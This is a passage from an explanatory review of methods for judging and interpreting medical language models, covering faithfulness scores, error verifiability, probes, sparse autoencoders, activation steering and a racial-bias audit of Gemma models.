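- A larger model writes questions based on the explanation, and the tested model judges whether the explanation answers them.
- The larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tested model earns points for switching.
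- The tested model names five important keywords, the researchers remove them, and the model earns points for replying that it no longer has enough information.

The overall score combines plausibility (*P*) and faithfulness (*F*) as 2*PF*/(*P* + *F*), so it is low if either is low. On QPain, a set of cases about pain treatment, Gemma 7B scored 0.79 for plausibility but 0.23 for faithfulness, giving 0.36 overall. Llama 3 8B scored 0.76 for plausibility and 0.58 for faithfulness, giving 0.66 overall. Gemma would have ranked higher if the models' explanations had only been compared with experts' explanations.

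However, *F* probably does not measure faithfulness. An explanation can contain the answers to questions about it without describing how the model worked. The points for switching reward a model for following whatever explanation it receives, which is close to the behaviour that Afolabi and colleagues counted as a weakness. The keyword test is the most relevant, but a model can do well on it by often replying "unknown", as the researchers noticed with Meditron. A hospital would learn more from the separate results than from the total.

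### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A doctor who has to accept or reject an answer needs an explanation that helps her do so correctly. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this property error verifiability. They measure it by asking a rater whether an answer is correct, once from the question and answer alone and once with the model's justification. This gives four situations:

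| Model's answer | Rater's verdict without the justification | What a good justification does |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts it | Leaves the verdict unchanged |
| Right | Rejects it | Changes the rater's mind |
| Wrong | Accepts it | Exposes the error |
| Wrong | Rejects it | Leaves the verdict unchanged |

The score is the rater's average accuracy across the four situations when shown the justification. A rater who accepts every answer is always right in the top two rows and always wrong in the bottom two, so they score 0.5 however accurate the model is. The measure includes wrong answers, which the study of ChatGPT's reasons for extracted facts left out.

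Zhu and colleagues tested seven models on mathematics and general knowledge, mostly with language models as raters. The most accurate models tended to have some of the lowest scores, because raters found their wrong answers harder to catch. Training on human preferences may be part of the cause, since it makes all answers read better. When raters saw one model's justifications, they caught 72% of the wrong maths answers they would otherwise have accepted, and this fell to 60% after the model had preference training.

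The researchers also asked 19 students to judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is small, and these students could often work out the answer themselves. The language models had time to reason when they judged an answer alone but not when they also saw the justification, so the justification was not the only difference between the two conditions.

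Adding outside information to the justifications helped consistently, while rewriting them in a clearer style or making them sound less certain when the model was unsure did not. For maths, the researchers rewrote each justification to point out where it disagreed with the model's other attempts at the same problem, which raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, which raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09.

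The same approach might help Mr K.'s doctor if software marked any step of a rationale that it could not confirm, such as the claim that Mr K. has no known lung disease. Zhu and colleagues did not study medical question answering, so the size of the benefit there is unknown.

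## What the model's internals can show

A developer who suspects that an estimate depends on the words "?early heart failure" can delete them from Mr K.'s note and run the system again, but she can test only the cues she has thought of. If she has the files that make up the model, she can also examine the numbers it computes while processing the note, which may lead her to cues that nobody suspected.

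A language model turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates that list in each layer. An activation rarely means anything by itself, so interpreting activations requires further tools.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tries to read one piece of information from the activations. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model separates Mr K.'s illnesses from his father's. She collects notes that mention heart attacks, marks whether each attack was the patient's or a relative's, and records the activations **h** at the mention. She then fits weights **w** and a constant *b* so that

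*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(**w**·**h** + *b*)))

is close to 1 for relatives and close to 0 for patients. If the probe also works on new notes, the activations contain the distinction.

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV to fit probes to eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. The probes predicted which of 17 broad ICD chapters, such as circulatory diseases, the patient's main diagnosis belonged to. Their average AUC was 0.90 to 0.93 in ten of the eleven models.

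A probe cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. A model might encode that the heart attack was the father's and still treat it as Mr K's own.

### Sparse autoencoders

Anyone who builds a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks the activations down into thousands of features, and people work out afterwards what each one represents. It is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation **x** into a longer list of feature values **f**, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

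**f** = ReLU(**W**ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = **W**_d **f** + **b**_d

The matrices **W** and the lists **b** are what the SAE learns, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ*S*(**f**).

The left-hand term measures the decoder's error in reconstructing the activation. *S*(**f**) is a penalty for using many features, for example the number of nonzero features, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

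Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can rebuild an activation with a squared error of 0.5 from two features, or 0.1 from ten. If λ, the penalty per feature, is 0.1, the totals of error and penalty are 0.7 and 1.1, so training favours two features. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.52 and 0.20, so training favours ten. The features an SAE finds therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

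Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which its value is highest, and they often have a language model write the label. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) found that public labels for Google's Gemma 2 models could be badly wrong for hospital notes. One feature labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" often responded to heart valve replacements. Another, labelled as being about highways, responded to words such as "bypass". Ahsan and Wallace had Llama 3.1 write new labels from discharge summaries.

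### Interventions

To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers change it and watch what happens. They can set it to zero, or add a multiple α of its direction **v** to the activation:

**h′** = **h** + α**v**

Ahsan and Wallace used this method to look for racial bias. Using discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, they searched for the features that best predicted whether a patient had reported being Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

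They then raised this feature while two Gemma models processed 500 short accounts of hospital stays and answered whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "Yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising the equivalent feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points. The prompt made each answer start with the patient's race, but none of the reasons given mentioned race.

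Replacing the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction has a side effect, but this cannot explain the result, because the feature for white patients went through the same step. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because Ahsan and Wallace chose the strength of the change partly for the many "Yes" answers it produced. The figures show that the models associate race with violence, but not how much a patient's race alters the models' ordinary outputs.

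### A coding model with a dictionary of concepts

The most detailed study of internals for medical coding is by Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *DILA*. DILA builds an SAE into a coding model so that people can read which concepts it connects with each code. It builds on the same medical language model as PLM-ICD and learned from MIMIC-III:

1. The SAE turns each token of the note into a list of features, each of which should stand for a medical concept.
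2. A table holds a weight for every pair of feature and code. DILA multiplies the token's feature values by the weights for a code and adds up the results, which gives the token's score for that code.
3. As in other coding models, the scores become attention weights, and DILA predicts the code from the weighted average of the original activations.

A developer can look up a code in the table without choosing a patient. For diabetes codes, the highest-weighted concepts include low blood sugar, obesity and disorders of the pancreas. If a drug such as metformin were among them, she would know that the model might code diabetes for Mr K. without a documented diagnosis. But the table explains only where the model's attention goes, because step 3 uses the original activations, and nobody has named what those contain.

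A licensed physician and a medical trainee tested 100 randomly chosen features. For each feature, they read five snippets of text, four that activated it and one that did not, and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded for 67% and 69% of the features, compared with 43% and 42% for the internal components of PLM-ICD and the 20% expected from guessing.

A medical version of Llama 3 took the same test on all 6,088 active features and passed on 3,524. If it answered at random whenever it found no pattern, a fifth of those answers would have been right by chance, so it probably found the pattern in nearer 2,900. It also wrote a label for each feature it had identified. Of the labels they checked, one expert agreed with 83% and the other with 92%. They rejected labels mostly for being too vague.

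The table also revealed mistakes in what the model had learned, such as a link between athlete's foot and ovarian cancer. Correcting such mistakes was harder. The model often wrongly assigned a code for injecting drugs that stop blood clotting, and the researchers found that it linked the code to concepts such as chromosome disorders. Deleting the wrong links reduced false positives from 164 to 158 but increased missed cases from 66 to 68.

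Wu and colleagues report that DILA assigns medical codes about as well as PLM-ICD, with an F1 of 54.9% against 54.6%. However, they retrained PLM-ICD on limited hardware, and its published score on the same data is 59.6%. DILA took a fraction of a second to generate explanations for one note, while KernelSHAP took 62 minutes.

Another paper on coding, *Beyond Label Attention* (2024), also uses dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong.

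### Models that answer questions and suggest diagnoses

In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on all kinds of text spend most of their features on common patterns and have few left for medicine. They trained SAEs on the activations of two Gemma 2 models as the models processed about 195,000 medical questions and answers. These SAEs accounted for 15–20% more of the variation in the activations than general-purpose ones did.

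Some of the new features would be useful for Mr K.'s note, including one for negation. GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels, and an automated test measured how well each label predicted which texts would activate the feature. A high score does not show that the feature is a medical concept. The label "infectious mononucleosis" had an F1 of 1.00, but "lapse" scored 0.97 although its feature activated on both a prolapsed heart valve and a prolapsed womb, which share little except the word. In a general-purpose SAE, features for "often" and for forms of "get" scored 0.98 and 0.99.

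O'Neill and colleagues mention human evaluations and experiments in controlling the model, but report no results for either. They also did not test whether the features explain the models' answers. About 94% of their examples came from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, so the features may not suit notes full of abbreviations and question marks.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested whether changing a model's activations changes its answers. They used SAEs to find a direction in the activations for each ICD chapter. They then added the direction for the correct chapter while a model read a discharge summary, and asked the model to choose the chapter from a list. In the five Qwen models, the probability of the correct answer rose by 4 to 8 percentage points. In the six Gemma models, it rose by at most 2 points, and for two of them the confidence interval included zero.

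These results warrant caution. In the published prompt, the chapter names do not match the code ranges beside them from the seventh option onwards. For example, the ICD-9 code for heart failure, 428, falls in the range given for diseases of the sense organs. If the models received that prompt, they had to choose between contradictory options. The published chapter counts also add up to 9,217 notes, although the study reports 8,617.

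In one Qwen model, the chapter was about equally easy to read at many depths, but intervening changed the probability of the correct answer by 28 points at one depth and by 2 at another. This supports the earlier warning about probes.

A model's internals can also reveal information that ordinary testing misses. II-Medical-8B, a medical model, gave the same answer for about 98% of the notes and scored 6.2%, roughly what guessing would achieve. Yet its activations clearly separated the chapters, and adding the right direction more than doubled the probability of the correct answer, to 13.5%. A developer who saw only the score might have concluded that the model had learned no medicine, but the fault was in how it turned what it had learned into an answer.

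The researchers also tried the method on open-ended diagnosis. When they kept the direction for the correct chapter switched on, three models named a diagnosis from that chapter in 1.1 to 2.3 more cases per hundred. A hospital could apply this only if it knew the right specialty beforehand. The researchers suggest using the department that the system serves, but a cardiology clinic's system might then push Mr K.'s diagnosis towards the heart even if he had anaemia. In their tests, steering towards the wrong chapter made the models' answers worse.

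In the final experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered questions about bones and joints under three different role instructions. A senior orthopaedic resident and a medical student compared the answers without knowing which instruction had produced them. The researchers predicted that the raters would prefer the answer with the stronger activation of the musculoskeletal direction. Excluding ties, they did so in 55.7% of 194 judgements, which chance could explain. The figure was 76% in the quarter of judgements where the activations differed most, but the researchers do not mention this split when describing their planned analysis. Both raters also judged the same pairs, so there were fewer independent comparisons than the totals suggest.

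Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies of language models' internals in medicine. Modi and colleagues examined why clinical reasoning varies, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues traced apparent triage errors to the output format. Related work on X-rays and on vital signs and laboratory values over time, such as *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), does not concern language models.

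### Who checked the labels

| Study | Source of the labels | Check on the labels | Clinicians' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (DILA) | A medical Llama 3 model | Odd-one-out test and ratings of the labels | A physician and a medical trainee did both |
| Ahsan and Wallace | Llama 3.1 | Automated prediction of which texts activate the feature | None described |
| O'Neill and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Automated prediction of which texts activate the feature | None described |
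| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | ICD chapters from hospital coders | Accuracy on notes set aside for testing | Two raters judged answers, not features |

Only DILA's labels were checked by people with medical training. The coders whose labels appear in the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues were classifying patients for billing and never saw any features.

### Objections and replies

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies of SAEs and gives reasons to doubt each step in getting from a model's activations to an explanation.

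SAEs may not recover the features that a model really has. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers test SAEs on artificial data built from known ones. In one such test with 128 features, an SAE recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 at a time, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. An SAE can also divide one concept among several features, or let a specific feature take over part of a broader one. So if a feature for heart disease stays at zero on Mr K.'s note, the model may still have represented his suspected heart failure. O'Neill and colleagues add that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features if they start from different random values.

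Vaidyanathan and colleagues reply that their directions do not depend on one SAE. They trained a new one for II-Medical-8B, and its 17 chapter directions closely matched those from the borrowed SAE, with an average similarity of 0.835, where 1 is identical. However, each direction is the difference between the average reconstructed activation inside the chapter and outside it, so any two SAEs that reconstruct the activations well should produce similar directions, even if their individual features have nothing in common. The match therefore supports their claim about the directions, but it is not evidence that the individual features are also independent of the SAE.

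The labels are a separate problem, because a label that fits the strongest examples may fit unrelated features just as well. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore want researchers to test labels on difficult counterexamples. They also cite work in which SAEs got similar interpretability scores on a trained language model and on one with random weights, in several of the settings tested. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the coders' diagnoses instead of generated labels, which removes one source of error, but an ICD chapter is far too broad to show whether a model has detected a question mark.

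Interventions can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed the model's answer by activating a route the model did not normally use, so it did not reveal how the model had reached its original answer.

Simpler methods often do as well as SAEs or better. The reviewers recommend starting with a probe on the original activations to detect something already known. In a test of making a model reply in a chosen language, adding a direction taken straight from the activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the SAE-based version. The medical evidence is mixed. In the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the probes generally identified chapters at least as well as the best single SAE feature, but the SAE directions were better at changing the answer. In one model, they raised the probability of the correct chapter by up to 3.8 points, compared with 0.3 for directions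 taken straight from the activations.

Ahsan and Wallace compared their method with asking the model to avoid stereotypes. When a Gemma model wrote 500 invented case histories of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. The instruction reduced this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging risk from a patient's notes, removing the feature did not reliably reduce bias.

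The reviewers think SAEs are best suited to exploration, when nobody yet knows what to look for. They also note that DILA is a new system built to be readable, so its results do not show that SAEs can explain an existing coding model.

### Who can use these results now

None of the language-model studies described here gave clinicians information about a model's internals while they made decisions, or measured whether such information helped auditors find more faults. Fuellen, in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine*, likewise notes that little empirical work examines whether understanding how the models work helps clinicians judge their outputs. Claims about who benefits from this information are therefore based on what the methods can do, not on evidence from users.

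Mr K.'s doctor would gain little from seeing the model's internals. If her screen showed that a "heart failure" feature was active, she would learn that the model had represented heart failure, which its 70% estimate already implies. She could not check whether the feature was labeled correctly, and the label would not show whether Mr K. has the disease. A coder would gain even less, because an auditor wants documentation.

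The methods are more useful to a developer or an auditor, mainly for finding suspicions to test. Ahsan and Wallace saw that their models connected race with incarceration from the texts that activated the feature. An auditor who finds such a link can add a patient's race to real notes, leave everything else unchanged, and count how often the output changes. This test does not depend on the SAE or its labels, so a wrong label would waste the auditor's time but not lead her to a false conclusion. A hospital could then act on the result, for instance by not using the system to predict violence.

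Examining a model's internals requires access to its activations. The language models in these studies were all either open or trained by the researchers themselves. A hospital that sends its notes to a company's model over the internet normally receives only the output, so the company would have to examine the activations itself or give an outside auditor access to them.

To test whether access to a model's internal features helps auditors find faults, researchers could plant known faults in a model, such as relying on the diagnosis the doctor already suspects, and ask two groups of auditors to find them. One group would see only the model's outputs, and the other would also see its features. The comparison should count faults found, false alarms and hours spent, because an auditor reading thousands of features can easily find meaningless patterns.
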